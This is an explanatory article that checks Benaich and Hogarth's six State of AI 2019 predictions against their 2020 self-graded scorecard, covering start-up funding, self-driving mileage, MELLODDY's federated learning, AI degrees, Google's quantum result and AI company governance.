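# Benaich and Hogarth's State of AI 2019 predictions and their 2020 scorecard

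## The 2019 report and its six predictions

The State of AI Report is a yearly slide deck on artificial intelligence (AI) research, industry and politics. The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth published the first edition in June 2018. Each edition reviews the past year and lists a few predictions for the year ahead, which the authors grade a year later. Benaich and Hogarth made six predictions on 28 June 2019. On 1 October 2020 they graded four of them "Yes", one "Sort of" and one "No".

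In 2019 Benaich was a venture capitalist and Hogarth an angel investor, someone who puts personal money into young companies. Benaich had founded Air Street Capital, which backs AI companies, and Hogarth had stakes in more than 50 start-ups, according to KDnuggets' *State of AI Report 2019* (2019), a notice on a data science news site. Thornhill (2020), in *State of AI report*, an article for the start-up news site Sifted, called them two of the UK's most active angel investors in AI start-ups. Benaich has a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research. Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, built a computer vision system to classify breast biopsy images for a master's project, and later co-founded and ran the concert service Songkick. In June 2023 he became chair of the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which is now the AI Security Institute. Benaich has continued the report and introduced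 its ninth edition in October 2026 in *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026).

Investors see funding rounds and new companies early, which helps them make forecasts, but they also have money at stake. In *State of AI Report*, which grades the 2019 predictions, Hogarth and Benaich (2020) declared conflicts of interest as investors in, or advisers to, companies whose work they cited. Hogarth listed six holdings and Benaich, together with Air Street, listed eight. One of the eight was PolyAI, a London company whose small dialogue model has its own slide in the report. Two of Hogarth's six, Chorus.ai and ComplyAdvantage, are among the eleven companies they named as evidence for their prediction about start-up funding. Hogarth was also chair of Phasecraft, a quantum software company, while grading a prediction about quantum start-ups. That post is in his biographical note but not in the list of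 conflicts. These interests don't make any grade wrong, but they are a good reason to check the evidence independently.

The six predictions came from *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019), which was largely about language. It described models that learned from large collections of unlabelled text and then applied that knowledge to other tasks, and it compared this change to the one ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures, had brought about in image recognition. It also reported that OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, beat the world champion team in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against other players. Other parts covered growing investment, the expansion of AI teaching at universities (MIT proposed 50 new faculty positions), government strategies and China. At least two of the predictions extended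 these developments into the following year. Benaich and Hogarth expected new companies to take up the language research and universities to create AI degrees.

The 2020 report's closing note dates the previous edition to 26 June 2019, but that edition's official page gives 28 June, the date Benaich (2019) had announced in a newsletter earlier that year. The later date is almost certainly right, and the difference doesn't affect any of the grades.

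### The predictions and their grades

The 2019 report contained six predictions, while every other edition from 2018 to 2026 had between eight and ten. The State of AI Report website now gives "roughly ten" as the usual number, which fits recent editions.

Natural language processing (NLP) is software that analyses, understands or produces human language. Machine learning (ML) is software that learns a task from data, and its privacy-preserving forms let an organisation train a model on sensitive records without exposing them. GAFAM stands for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Quantum machine learning is machine learning on quantum computers, which use the physics of very small systems to calculate. A company's governance model determines who controls it and whom its managers answer to.

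The table shows the full 2019 predictions beside the shorter versions on the 2020 scorecard, the slide on which Hogarth and Benaich graded the previous year's predictions. The full versions are still on the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* page, alongside later forecasts. Quotation marks enclose Hogarth and Benaich's own words.

| Subject | Full prediction, June 2019 | Shortened version, October 2020 | Grade |
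|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up funding | A "wave of new start-ups" will apply "the recent breakthroughs from NLP research", and together they will raise more than $100 million "in the next 12 months". | "New natural language processing companies raise $100M in 12 months." | Yes |
| Self-driving miles | Self-driving technology will stay "largely at the R&D stage", and no company developing it will drive "more than 15M miles in 2019", which is about what 1,000 Californian drivers cover in a year. | "No autonomous driving company drives >15M miles in 2019." | Yes |
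| Private data | A "non-GAFAM Fortune 2000 company" will adopt privacy-preserving ML techniques to "beef up their data security and user privacy policy". | "Privacy-preserving ML adopted by a F2000 company other than GAFAM", with the five GAFAM companies named in brackets. | Yes |
| AI degrees | "Institutions of higher education establish purpose-built AI undergraduate degrees to fill talent void." | "Unis build de novo undergrad AI degrees." | Yes |
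| Quantum start-ups | Google will have "a major breakthrough in quantum computing hardware", with the effect of "triggering the formation of at least 5 new startups" that attempt quantum machine learning. | "Google has major quantum breakthrough and 5 new startups" with a focus on quantum ML are formed. | Sort of |
| Company governance | As AI systems grow more powerful, their governance will become "a bigger topic", and "at least one major AI company" will make "a substantial change to their governance model". | "Governance of AI becomes key issue", and one major AI company makes a "substantial governance model change". | No |

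None of the six predictions concerns government regulation. The last one uses the word "governance", but the prediction is that an AI company will change how it runs itself. The public scorecard files it under "Safety" and the other five under "Industry", "Talent" and "Research". By contrast, two of the eight predictions from 2018 depended directly on governments: one was that a rich country's government would block the sale of a machine learning company to an American or Chinese buyer, and the other was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. Benaich and Hogarth still gave politics its own section in 2019, but they made no forecast about it.

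### Splitting a prediction into conditions

Most of these predictions make several claims at once. A condition is one separately checkable part of a prediction, such as a sum, a date, a type of company or a cause. The quantum prediction shows how the splitting works. For it to come true:

- Google must have a major breakthrough in quantum computing hardware;
- at least five new start-ups must form;
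- those start-ups must be trying to do quantum machine learning;
- Google's breakthrough must be what triggered their formation.

The 2019 list is headed as predictions for the next 12 months, so all of this also has a time limit. The prediction is fully right only if every condition holds, and different conditions need different evidence. A list of companies with their founding dates would show how many were formed, but not whether Google's announcement was the cause, because a company founded a month after it may have been in preparation for a year. "Major" has no defined threshold, so whoever grades the prediction has to choose one. The same is true of "substantial" and "bigger topic" in the governance prediction.

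The shortened 2020 wordings remove several conditions from the predictions. This tends to help the forecaster, because removing a condition can make a prediction easier to fulfil but never harder. In the quantum prediction, "triggering" became "and", so one event no longer has to cause the other. The start-up prediction originally required new companies that applied the recent breakthroughs in NLP research. The short version still requires new companies but would admit one that used much older language technology. The private-data prediction no longer includes the purpose of strengthening the adopting company's own data security and user privacy policy.

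The other three changed less. The self-driving prediction lost its general statement about the state of the technology but kept the number that made it checkable. The comparison with California only illustrates that number, since 15 million miles shared among 1,000 drivers is 15,000 miles each. The prediction about degrees no longer gave the shortage of talent as a motive. In the governance prediction, "a bigger topic" became "key issue", which is if anything more demanding. So not every edit favoured Benaich and Hogarth, and a scorecard that fits on one slide has to abbreviate. But the predictions should still be graded on their full wording. Benaich and Hogarth now say much the same on their page for the 2019 edition, where they say a fair review has to preserve the numbers and the organisations or behaviours that the original wording named. The shortening left the numbers almost intact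 and mostly removed behaviours and causes.

### How the authors graded themselves

Hogarth and Benaich graded their predictions on a single slide, with columns for the prediction, the grade and the evidence. The evidence is about a line for each prediction. For start-up funding it is a list of companies and sums, and for governance it is "Nope, business as usual." The slide does not define "Yes", "Sort of" or "No". Hogarth and Benaich introduced the grading as a performance review "to keep us honest". KDnuggets had already credited them with promoting honesty and accountability when they scored their 2018 predictions the same way.

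Benaich and Hogarth deserve some credit for publishing their predictions, verdicts and reasons, which gives others what they need to disagree. But they were judging their own work. They thanked nine outside reviewers of the 2020 report, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, without saying whether any of them had looked at the grades.

The State of AI Report website now gives a fuller account of the rules, with "Yes", "Sort of" and "No" renamed hit, partial and miss. A partial is a prediction that pointed in the right direction but failed a specific condition, for example by getting the event right but its size wrong, or the trend right but the company wrong. According to the website, the authors grade the predictions themselves, and readers should treat partials with "appropriate suspicion". Hits warrant at least as much suspicion, because the same two people awarded them and a "Yes"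 is a stronger claim than a "Sort of", implying that no condition failed. A generous grader can raise a partial to a hit as easily as a miss to a partial. The authors also promise never to revise a verdict quietly, and the public scorecard for 2019 still shows the results from October 2020: four hits, one partial and one miss.

The dates also leave some room for doubt, because the 12 months from 28 June 2019 ended on 28 June 2020, but the grades came out on 1 October 2020, about 15 months after the predictions. The list's heading sets the 12-month limit for five of the predictions, and only the start-up prediction repeats it. The self-driving prediction instead covers calendar year 2019, which was almost half over when Benaich and Hogarth published the prediction and had been over for nine months when they graded it.

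Grading late is sensible, since news of an event in June may not come out until August. The risk is that an event from July, August or September 2020 counts towards a prediction whose deadline had passed. This is hard to rule out from the scorecard, because only the evidence for the quantum prediction includes a date. Readers have to look up the dates of the funding rounds, the university programmes and the use of privacy-preserving methods.

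Benaich and Hogarth gave no probabilities for their six predictions, so readers cannot tell how confident they were in each. Suppose one forecaster had given the self-driving prediction a 95% chance and the governance prediction 30%, while another had given both 95%. Without those probabilities, both forecasters would get the same official grades, "Yes" for self-driving and "No" for governance, even though the first judged the governance prediction far better.

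## Predictions with a number in them: start-up funding, self-driving miles and quantum start-ups

Three of the six predictions contained a figure: more than $100 million for new language start-ups, no more than 15 million miles for any self-driving company, and at least five new companies in quantum machine learning. The first two got a "Yes" and the third a "Sort of". Most of the difficulty in scoring them is in deciding what to count.

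### Start-up funding

Benaich and Hogarth expected a wave of language start-ups because of the gains from pretrained language models. Before these models, a company that wanted software to sort insurance claims usually had to collect many examples, pay people to label them and train a model from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned a good deal about grammar and meaning, for instance by predicting words that its developers have hidden, so a company can train it a little further on far fewer examples of its own. The best-known model of this kind was BERT, which Google released in October 2018 for anyone to use.

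The technology spread quickly. Hogarth and Benaich reported in 2020 that BERT had gone from publication to large-scale use in search engines within 12 months, and that more than 1,000 companies were running models from the software library of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. But the prediction was about new companies, and the search engines that used BERT belonged to Google and Microsoft.

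Hogarth and Benaich supported their "Yes" by naming eleven companies and adding "and many more!" The table shows the funding figure they reported for each company and the year it started.

| Company | What its software does | Sum raised | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong.io | Analyses sales calls | $200M | 2015 |
| ASAPP | Assists customer service staff | $185M | 2014 |
| HyperScience | Reads forms and documents | $60M | 2014 |
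| ComplyAdvantage | Screens for financial crime | $50M | 2014 |
| K Health | Assesses medical symptoms | $48M | 2016 |
| Chorus.ai | Analyses sales calls | $45M | 2015 |
| Eigen | Extracts data from documents | $37M | 2014 |
| Rasa | Builds chat and voice assistants | $26M | 2016 |
| Signal | Monitors news media | $25M | 2013 |
| Ironscales | Blocks fraudulent email | $23M | 2014 |
| Cresta | Coaches sales and service staff | $21M | 2017 |

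The total is $720 million, more than seven times the threshold. Without Chorus.ai and ComplyAdvantage, the two companies in which Hogarth had invested, it is $625 million.

Excluding late rounds does not change the result. The 12 months ended in late June 2020, so the rounds that ComplyAdvantage announced in July and Gong announced in August should not count. Without them, the total is $470 million. Other rounds could also be late, but the five smallest on the list add up to $132 million, so at least seven of the eleven companies would have to drop out before the total fell below $100 million.

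The meaning of "new", which Benaich and Hogarth never defined, matters much more and can decide the grade. All eleven companies are older than both the prediction and BERT. If a new start-up is one founded after the research it was supposed to apply, the eligible total is zero. A looser definition, which accepts any company under four years old in June 2019, admits K Health, Rasa and Cresta. Together they raised $95 million, just short of the threshold. Raising the age limit by one year adds Gong and Chorus.ai and brings the total to $340 million, before any allowance for late rounds.

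For the prediction to hold, the start-ups must also apply the recent breakthroughs. An older company can adopt a new model, and some of these probably did. Hogarth and Benaich describe how ComplyAdvantage used deep learning to find news reports that link people or firms to financial crime. The company also used machine translation to produce training examples in other languages, which cut the preparation time from 20 weeks for English to less than two weeks for each further European language. This is a plausible use of recent research. But the scorecard lists only names and sums, and a funding round pays for a whole business, so it is weak evidence that the business depends on any particular method.

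The $100 million threshold was also low. Hogarth and Benaich expected AI companies to raise more than $25 billion in 2020 in rounds of over $15 million each, and the threshold was 0.4% of that. ASAPP's round would have met it without the other ten. Start-ups don't raise that much as easily in every field, though. A year later, Hogarth and Benaich predicted that Chinese and European defence start-ups would together raise over $100 million, and the State of AI Report website records that prediction as a miss.

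Given the prediction's full wording, "Sort of" seems a better grade than "Yes". Investors put a lot of money into language software, but the named recipients were established companies raising later rounds. The "many more" might include enough new companies to justify the "Yes", but Hogarth and Benaich would have to name them.

### Self-driving miles

According to the 2019 report, the average Californian driver covers 14,435 miles a year. The 1,000 drivers in the prediction would therefore cover about 14.4 million miles, which Benaich and Hogarth rounded up to 15 million.

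Hogarth and Benaich supported their "Yes" by citing 1.45 million miles for Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, 831,000 for General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, and 108,000 for the Chinese company Baidu. These California test miles match the company-by-company table in The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* (2020). The table also shows that they left out Pony.ai, which came third with 174,845 miles, ahead of Baidu in fourth. The omission doesn't affect the grade, since Pony.ai was also far below the limit.

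The bigger problem is that the prediction covered driving everywhere, while these figures cover only California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collects them from companies with testing permits, and the California DMV (2020) gave a total of about 2.88 million miles for December 2018 to November 2019. Companies did not have to report driving in other states, on private roads or in simulation. They could also leave out systems below Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, which a human driver must supervise all the time. All the companies testing in California together drove less than a fifth of the limit, so the state's figures alone were unlikely to prove the prediction wrong. The Robot Report quoted Waymo's response to the DMV figures, in which the company said that its real-world driving was mainly outside California and that most of its large-scale driving was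 in Phoenix.

Waymo's publications allow a better estimate. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) reported in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that Waymo drove 6.1 million self-driving miles with a trained operator on board in its Phoenix service area during calendar year 2019. Adding the 1.45 million from California gives about 7.5 million, though the two periods differ by a month, which makes little difference here. The true total was somewhat higher, because Waymo also tested in Michigan, Texas, Florida and Washington, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

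Waymo's announcements give a rough upper limit for its 2019 mileage. *Autonomous cars need better safety metrics to move the industry forward* (VentureBeat, 2020) reports that Waymo had driven 10 million miles by October 2018 and 20 million by early January 2020. Ten million miles in 15 months is 8 million a year. Pressman (2020), in *Waymo Reaches 20 Million Miles of Autonomous Driving*, quotes the chief executive, John Krafcik, as saying that Waymo drove the second 10 million in "about the past year". Even if all those miles fell in 2019, the year's total would be around 10 million. These are round numbers, and Waymo still described its total as "over 20 million" through September 2020, but the 2019 figure would have to be off by about 5 million miles to change the answer.

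Probably no competitor had driven further. Yandex and Baidu had each driven only about a million miles in total by the second half of 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Waymo's autonomous cars have driven 20 million miles on public roads*. Cruise's co-founder had told investors in late 2017 that the company would soon be adding a million test miles a month, or 12 million a year, but it drove less than a million miles in California during the entire 2019 reporting period.

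So the "Yes" is right, although the evidence on the scorecard doesn't establish it. That evidence also makes the forecast look safer than it was, because the limit is ten times Waymo's California mileage but only one and a half to two times the company's probable total. Waymo had just doubled its lifetime mileage in little more than a year, and a forecaster in June 2019 could reasonably have expected faster growth.

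Counting driver-assistance miles would reverse the result. Tesla reported only 12.2 test miles in California, but Hogarth and Benaich noted that hundreds of thousands of its cars had Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. If 100,000 owners had each used it for 150 miles in 2019, or two to three hours on a motorway, they would have reached 15 million miles. Tesla almost certainly passed that figure many times over. Another system, Comma.ai's openpilot, had driven 25 million miles by October 2020, though that is a running total rather than a figure for one year.

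Counting those miles would be unfair to Benaich and Hogarth, because their prediction would then probably have been false on the day they published it, which suggests that they meant something else. They also wrote that self-driving technology would stay largely in research and development, which doesn't describe a feature that Tesla was already selling. The research and development part of the prediction held up well. By early 2020 Waymo's Phoenix services gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and Schwall and colleagues put the share without a human behind the wheel at 5% to 10%. From January 2019 to September 2020, Waymo's cars drove 65,000 miles there in fully driverless mode, about 1% of what they drove with an operator in 2019 alone.

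Waymo now adds about 50 million autonomous miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The kind of evidence used in the 2020 scorecard would leave out nearly all of those miles. The California DMV (2026) reported that all holders of testing permits combined drove a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, so by that measure no company has yet passed 15 million miles.

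### Quantum start-ups

The first part of the quantum prediction was a breakthrough by Google, and the company announced one in October 2019. Its Sycamore chip had 54 qubits, the quantum counterpart of the bits in an ordinary computer, and 53 of them worked. Google's researchers ran a random sequence of operations on the working qubits and then measured them, which produced a string of 53 zeros and ones. They repeated this about a million times and tested whether the strings followed the pattern expected from quantum physics, which makes some strings more likely than others.

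An ordinary computer can in principle work out the same pattern, but a full description of 53 qubits takes 2⁵³ numbers, or about 9 quadrillion. Sycamore finished in 200 seconds. Google estimated that the most powerful supercomputer of the time would have needed 10,000 years. The company called this "quantum supremacy", meaning that a quantum computer had done something, useful or not, that no ordinary computer could do in a reasonable time. The task itself had little practical use.

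IBM disputed the estimate within days. Google had compared Sycamore with Summit, an IBM-built supercomputer, and had assumed that Summit's working memory was too small to hold all the numbers. IBM's researchers argued, without running the calculation, that Summit could keep them on its disks and finish in two and a half days at most. If they were right, Sycamore was still about 1,000 times faster, but Summit could do the task in a practical amount of time.

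Later simulations further weakened Google's claim. In 2021 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences completed the sampling task in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. They used a better algorithm and aimed only for the noisy chip's modest accuracy. By 2024, teams with larger clusters could do the task faster than Sycamore had.

The chip was still an advance, because no earlier processor had run such a large and complex quantum circuit accurately enough for this test. The simulations showed that Google had underestimated ordinary computers, but the prediction was about quantum hardware, so the first condition holds. Hogarth and Benaich called the result "monumental" and correctly presented the 10,000 years as Google's estimate, but they should have mentioned IBM's objection, which was a year old by then.

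The prediction also required Google's result to trigger the formation of five quantum machine learning start-ups. Hogarth and Benaich wrote that many quantum companies had launched in 2019 but that only four were explicitly working on quantum machine learning: Cambridge Quantum, Rahko, Xanadu and QC Ware. But all four predate the prediction (Cambridge Quantum and QC Ware started in 2014, Xanadu in 2016 and Rahko in 2018), so Google's result cannot have triggered their formation, and the strict count is zero.

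Other companies may have formed because of Sycamore, but the scorecard lists none, and they would have had only about eight months to form before the deadline. Hogarth and Benaich themselves thought it "extremely unclear" whether quantum computers would be useful for machine learning any time soon, and founders who agreed had little reason to start such a company.

Hogarth chaired Phasecraft, which started in 2019 and writes quantum software, mainly for simulating materials. It was a new quantum company but did not specialise in machine learning, so Benaich and Hogarth were right to leave it out of their count. The chair of a quantum company benefits when people get excited about quantum hardware, so the role belonged in the list of conflicts, though there is no sign that it affected the grade.

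"Sort of" is still defensible, because Google's breakthrough did happen within the 12 months. But the explanation was too generous in implying that the prediction fell only one start-up short, since none of the evidence shows that the breakthrough led to any new companies.

### What a threshold settles

A forecaster who gives a number can't move the target afterwards. Two people who disagree about Waymo's mileage can still agree on the grade if both of their estimates fall below the limit of 15 million miles. This makes the self-driving prediction the easiest of the three to check, even though Benaich and Hogarth used the wrong figures.

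However, a numerical prediction is only as precise as its description of what to count. The same eleven companies contribute anywhere from nothing to $720 million, depending on what "new" means. The quantum count is four if founding dates are ignored, but the original wording makes clear that they matter, so the count is zero.

A few more words in June 2019 would have removed most of this doubt. Benaich and Hogarth could have limited the funding prediction to companies founded since the start of 2018, and the mileage prediction to cars that drive themselves without constant human supervision, on public roads anywhere in the world. "Triggering" is harder to clarify, because founders rarely have a single reason for starting a company. Benaich and Hogarth could have specified five companies founded after Google's announcement whose founders publicly gave it as a reason, or made two separate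 predictions with no causal claim.

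## Predictions about institutions: private data, AI degrees and company governance

The other three predictions were that a large company would adopt privacy-preserving machine learning, that universities would create AI degrees, and that an AI company would change its governance model. None included a sum or a count, so Hogarth and Benaich graded them by looking for examples. They gave the first two a "Yes" and the third a "No".

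### Private data

The evidence for the private-data prediction is MELLODDY (spelled "MELLODY" in the scorecard), a European drug-discovery project. Ten pharmaceutical companies took part: Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. Two universities, the chipmaker Nvidia and four specialist organisations supplied the technology.

Drug companies use machine learning to predict how a molecule will behave in laboratory tests, for example whether it will be toxic. More test results usually mean better predictions, but each company treats its own results as trade secrets. Federated learning lets companies train a model together while each keeps control of its data. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe how MELLODDY did this. A round of training has four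 steps:

1. Every company starts with the same model, which is a large set of adjustable numbers.
2. Each company tries the model on some of its own test results and works out how to change the numbers to reduce the errors.
3. Each company sends these changes, but not the test results, to a central server.
4. The server adds up the changes and returns the total, which every company applies to its copy of the model.

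The companies repeat this until the model stops improving. It works because the error they want to reduce is a weighted sum,

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₁₀L₁₀,

where L₁ is the model's error on the first company's data and w₁ is the weight given to that company. The best small change for the whole sum is the weighted sum of the best small changes for each part, and each company can calculate its own part alone. By default MELLODDY weighted every data point equally, so companies with more data had more influence.

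The companies also wanted to hide which tests they ran, so the model had two parts. A shared "trunk" turned a molecule's chemical structure into a general description, and each company's private "head" used that description to predict the results of its own tests. The companies sent only changes to the trunk to the server.

Even those changes can reveal private data. Someone who saw a single company's changes could tell with over 90% accuracy whether it had trained on a particular compound. MELLODDY therefore used secure aggregation, in which companies add random numbers that cancel out when summed. Suppose one company needs to send 3 and another 5, and they secretly agree on the number 7. The first sends 3 + 7 = 10 and the second sends 5 − 7 = −2. The total is still 8, but neither message reveals the original number. The companies added another number that only they could remove, so the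 server did not learn the total either.

A company could still work out from the total that someone had used a compound, though not who. If a competitor left the project, the company could compare the totals before and after and identify that competitor as the user, so Oldenhof and colleagues suggested a legal rule that companies join or leave only in groups. They decided against differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy by adding noise that does not cancel, because it made the model too inaccurate.

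By 2022 all ten companies had better models than they could train alone, according to *MELLODDY* (2022), the main scientific paper, which covers 2.6 billion data points on more than 21 million molecules. The joint models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% better at estimating how active they were. These percentages are shares of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so a 4% gain would raise a score of 0.70 to 0.712 out of 1. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by about 10%. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* calls the improvements modest. A former AstraZeneca scientist told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, that companies that contributed a lot of data gained little, while those that contributed little gained more.

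MELLODDY clearly meets the condition about the type of company. *Fortune* has no list of 2,000 companies, so Benaich and Hogarth presumably meant the Forbes Global 2000. Either GSK or Novartis would qualify.

The dates fit the prediction less well. Kubermatic's *We Are Excited to Be in the Consortium Kicking Off MELLODDY* (2019) announced the launch on 3 June 2019, 25 days before the prediction, when all ten companies had already joined. The project's coordinator announced the finished platform and the first joint training run in Owkin's *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020) on 16 September 2020, about 11 weeks after the 12 months ended. The run may have taken place earlier, and a sympathetic grader could count the year of building and security checks as adoption, but the companies had committed to the project before the prediction.

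"Adopted" is also a strong word for a research project. AstraZeneca's Ola Engkvist, who worked on MELLODDY, described the project to Amsen as "an experiment to understand the technology". The companies paid just over half of the €18.4 million budget, or around €1 million each over three years, and the European Union funded the rest.

The prediction also said that the company would adopt the technology to strengthen its "data security and user privacy policy". In their slide on MELLODDY, Hogarth and Benaich quote the prediction only as far as "Fortune 2000 company" and do not mark the cut. The omission matters because MELLODDY's data came from molecules, not users. *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (Borfitz, 2019) reports that Hugo Ceulemans of Janssen, who led the project, expected the EU's personal-data rules to apply only if the technology later moved to clinical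 data.

Data security fits better, since the platform had to pass an independent audit, which CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists among the project's achievements. However, the companies had previously protected these data by not sharing them at all. MELLODDY let them use the data in a new way at a risk they could accept, which is different from making the data safer.

A project that Intel and the University of Pennsylvania announced in May 2020 would have come closer to fulfilling the prediction. In it, 29 hospitals and research institutions would use federated learning to train a model on patients' brain scans. But Intel was supplying the technology to others, not using it to protect its own users.

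On the evidence offered, "Sort of" is a better grade than "Yes". The prediction may still have come true, because only one of about 2,000 companies had to meet its full wording, but Hogarth and Benaich did not identify one that did.

### AI degrees

The scorecard lists four institutions that created AI degrees. Only Singapore's clearly fits the prediction.

Carnegie Mellon University established its AI degree too early to fulfil the prediction, which was about universities establishing such degrees. It announced the bachelor's degree, the first in AI at a US university, on 10 May 2018 and opened it that autumn (Spice, 2018, *Carnegie Mellon Launches Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence*). The scorecard instead cites the graduation of the "first cohort", which did fall within the 12 months. However, *CMU's AI Undergraduate Program Will Confer Its First Degrees* (Spice, 2020) reports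 that only two students from an initial cohort of 18 graduated in May 2020.

New York University (NYU) launched its undergraduate major in September 2019, as predicted, but in data science rather than AI. Washington Square News (2019) reported that students would take five new data science courses and four each in computer science and mathematics. AI uses much of the same material, so the major might count under a generous reading of the prediction, but it was not a purpose-built AI degree and NYU did not describe it as one.

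Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) matched the prediction's subject but not its degree level. Its October 2019 launch statement, *Abu Dhabi Announces the Establishment of the World's First Graduate Level AI*, listed only master's degrees and doctorates. Teaching had not begun when Hogarth and Benaich graded the prediction, because the pandemic delayed the first classes from autumn 2020 to January 2021.

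Hogarth and Benaich nevertheless gave MBZUAI its own slide as the outcome of this prediction. There they quote their prediction as "purpose-built AI degrees", without the word "undergraduate". MBZUAI fits that wording but not the original. The slide also mentions a bachelor's degree in maths and data science for AI at Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi, which is a better example but is not on the scorecard.

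The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) meets every condition. On 10 January 2020 it announced a Bachelor of Science in design and AI for students entering that year (SUTD, 2020). It expected a "huge demand" for people who could combine the two subjects, which matches the predicted motive of filling a "talent void". Design is a large part of the degree, but the university built the programme around AI from the start.

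Three of the four examples fail, and the one remaining university is not quite enough to support a prediction about "institutions". The "Yes" is still right because there was much stronger evidence from China, where the Ministry of Education approved AI as an undergraduate major at 35 universities in March 2019 and at another 180 in early 2020. The prediction was also safe, since Carnegie Mellon and the first 35 Chinese universities had already acted before Benaich and Hogarth published it.

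AI bachelor's degrees have continued to spread. MBZUAI admitted its first 115 undergraduates in August 2025 (Nasir, 2025, *Inside Abu Dhabi's elite AI undergraduate programme*), and the University of Southern California planned to admit its first cohort in autumn 2026 (USC Viterbi, 2025). These degrees were still uncommon in the United States in 2025, when JPT's *Rice University To Launch Bachelor of Science in AI in Fall 2025* described Rice as joining a "small number" of institutions.

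### Company governance

Benaich and Hogarth had good reason to expect changes in how AI companies govern themselves. Their 2019 report had a slide on oversight problems at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. In March 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI, then dissolved it just over a week later after employees objected to one of its members. When Google took over the health work of DeepMind, the London AI lab owned by Google's parent Alphabet, DeepMind lost the independent panel that reviewed that work.

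OpenAI had already made the sort of substantial governance change that Benaich and Hogarth predicted, but it did so three months before the prediction, so the change cannot count towards it. OpenAI began as a non-profit. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, which was capped at 100 times their investment for first-round investors. The non-profit's board kept control.

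The main candidates from the following 12 months are in the table.

| Date | Company | What happened | Did the governance model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion | No, the non-profit's board kept control |
| December 2019 | Alphabet | Sundar Pichai replaced Larry Page as chief executive | No, Page and Sergey Brin kept most of the votes |
| April 2020 | Facebook | A court approved a settlement requiring an independent privacy committee on the board | Yes, for privacy |
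| May 2020 | Facebook | The company named the first members of its Oversight Board, which can overrule it on individual posts | Yes, for decisions about content |
| June 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | They stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to police | No, these were decisions about products |

Between the deadline and the scorecard, OpenAI also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, but that was a commercial deal and left the board in charge.

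Facebook is the difficult case. It was a major AI company, and Hogarth and Benaich reported that its PyTorch software was fast overtaking Google's TensorFlow in research papers. The privacy settlement, which the Federal Trade Commission had announced in July 2019 with a $5 billion penalty, reduced Mark Zuckerberg's control over privacy decisions, and he could not dismiss the privacy committee's members alone. This change satisfied the literal wording of the prediction, which required only that a major AI company make "a substantial change to their governance model".

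But the prediction's premise was that AI systems would become more powerful, and neither change at Facebook responded to that. The settlement followed the misuse of people's personal data, and the Oversight Board dealt with disputes over posts. A regulator had also forced the settlement on the company. Hogarth and Benaich could reasonably decide that the second half of the prediction had failed, although "business as usual" is a poor description of Facebook's year.

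The first half of the prediction, that AI governance would become a bigger topic, probably came true. The European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI in February 2020, and a group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI that June. In their own summary of the year, Hogarth and Benaich wrote that two wrongful arrests involving facial recognition had brought the ethical risks "into sharp focus".

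Half of this prediction came true and half failed, as with the quantum prediction, where Google had its breakthrough but it did not lead to five start-ups. Benaich and Hogarth graded the quantum prediction "Sort of" and this one "No".

The two predictions could reasonably be scored differently. A breakthrough in quantum hardware was a specific event that might not have happened, so Benaich and Hogarth took a risk in predicting it. Their statement that AI governance would become "a bigger topic" was vague and very likely to come true as AI improved. If easy statements earned partial credit, forecasters could protect every bold prediction by adding one. On this view, the governance prediction failed because its main claim, that a company would change how it was governed, did not come true.

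Later grades do not follow that argument consistently, which weakens it. In 2025 Benaich, who has produced the report without Hogarth since 2023, predicted that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. The State of AI Report website lists this as a partial because opposition had become a campaign issue, though its effect on the results was still unknown. The prediction got credit because its topic had grown, but the governance prediction received no credit on that basis. Benaich was stricter with a prediction about Apple, which he graded a miss in 2025 because Apple's research had not driven the trend, even though on-device AI had shipped.

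Benaich and Hogarth marked themselves down by grading this prediction "No", so the inconsistency does not look like self-promotion, but "Sort of" would have been more consistent with their grade for the quantum prediction.

Benaich and Hogarth had identified a real pressure on AI companies, but larger changes came years after the 12 months their prediction covered. In 2023 Anthropic gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to choose a growing share of its directors, and in 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.

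### What one example can prove

One dated example can prove that something happened, so a single suitable company would have been enough to confirm the private-data prediction. An example alone cannot show that a development was new. Carnegie Mellon's degree, for instance, could be mistaken for a 2020 development, but it opened earlier. A few examples also cannot show that something was widespread. Four universities could be part of a worldwide trend or could have acted independently, but China's increase from 35 approved universities to 215 in a year is evidence of a trend.

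One good example would prove that a major AI company had changed its governance model, but supporting a "No" means checking all of them. Hogarth and Benaich's comment, "Nope, business as usual", doesn't show that they did this, and a check would have turned up Facebook's settlement.

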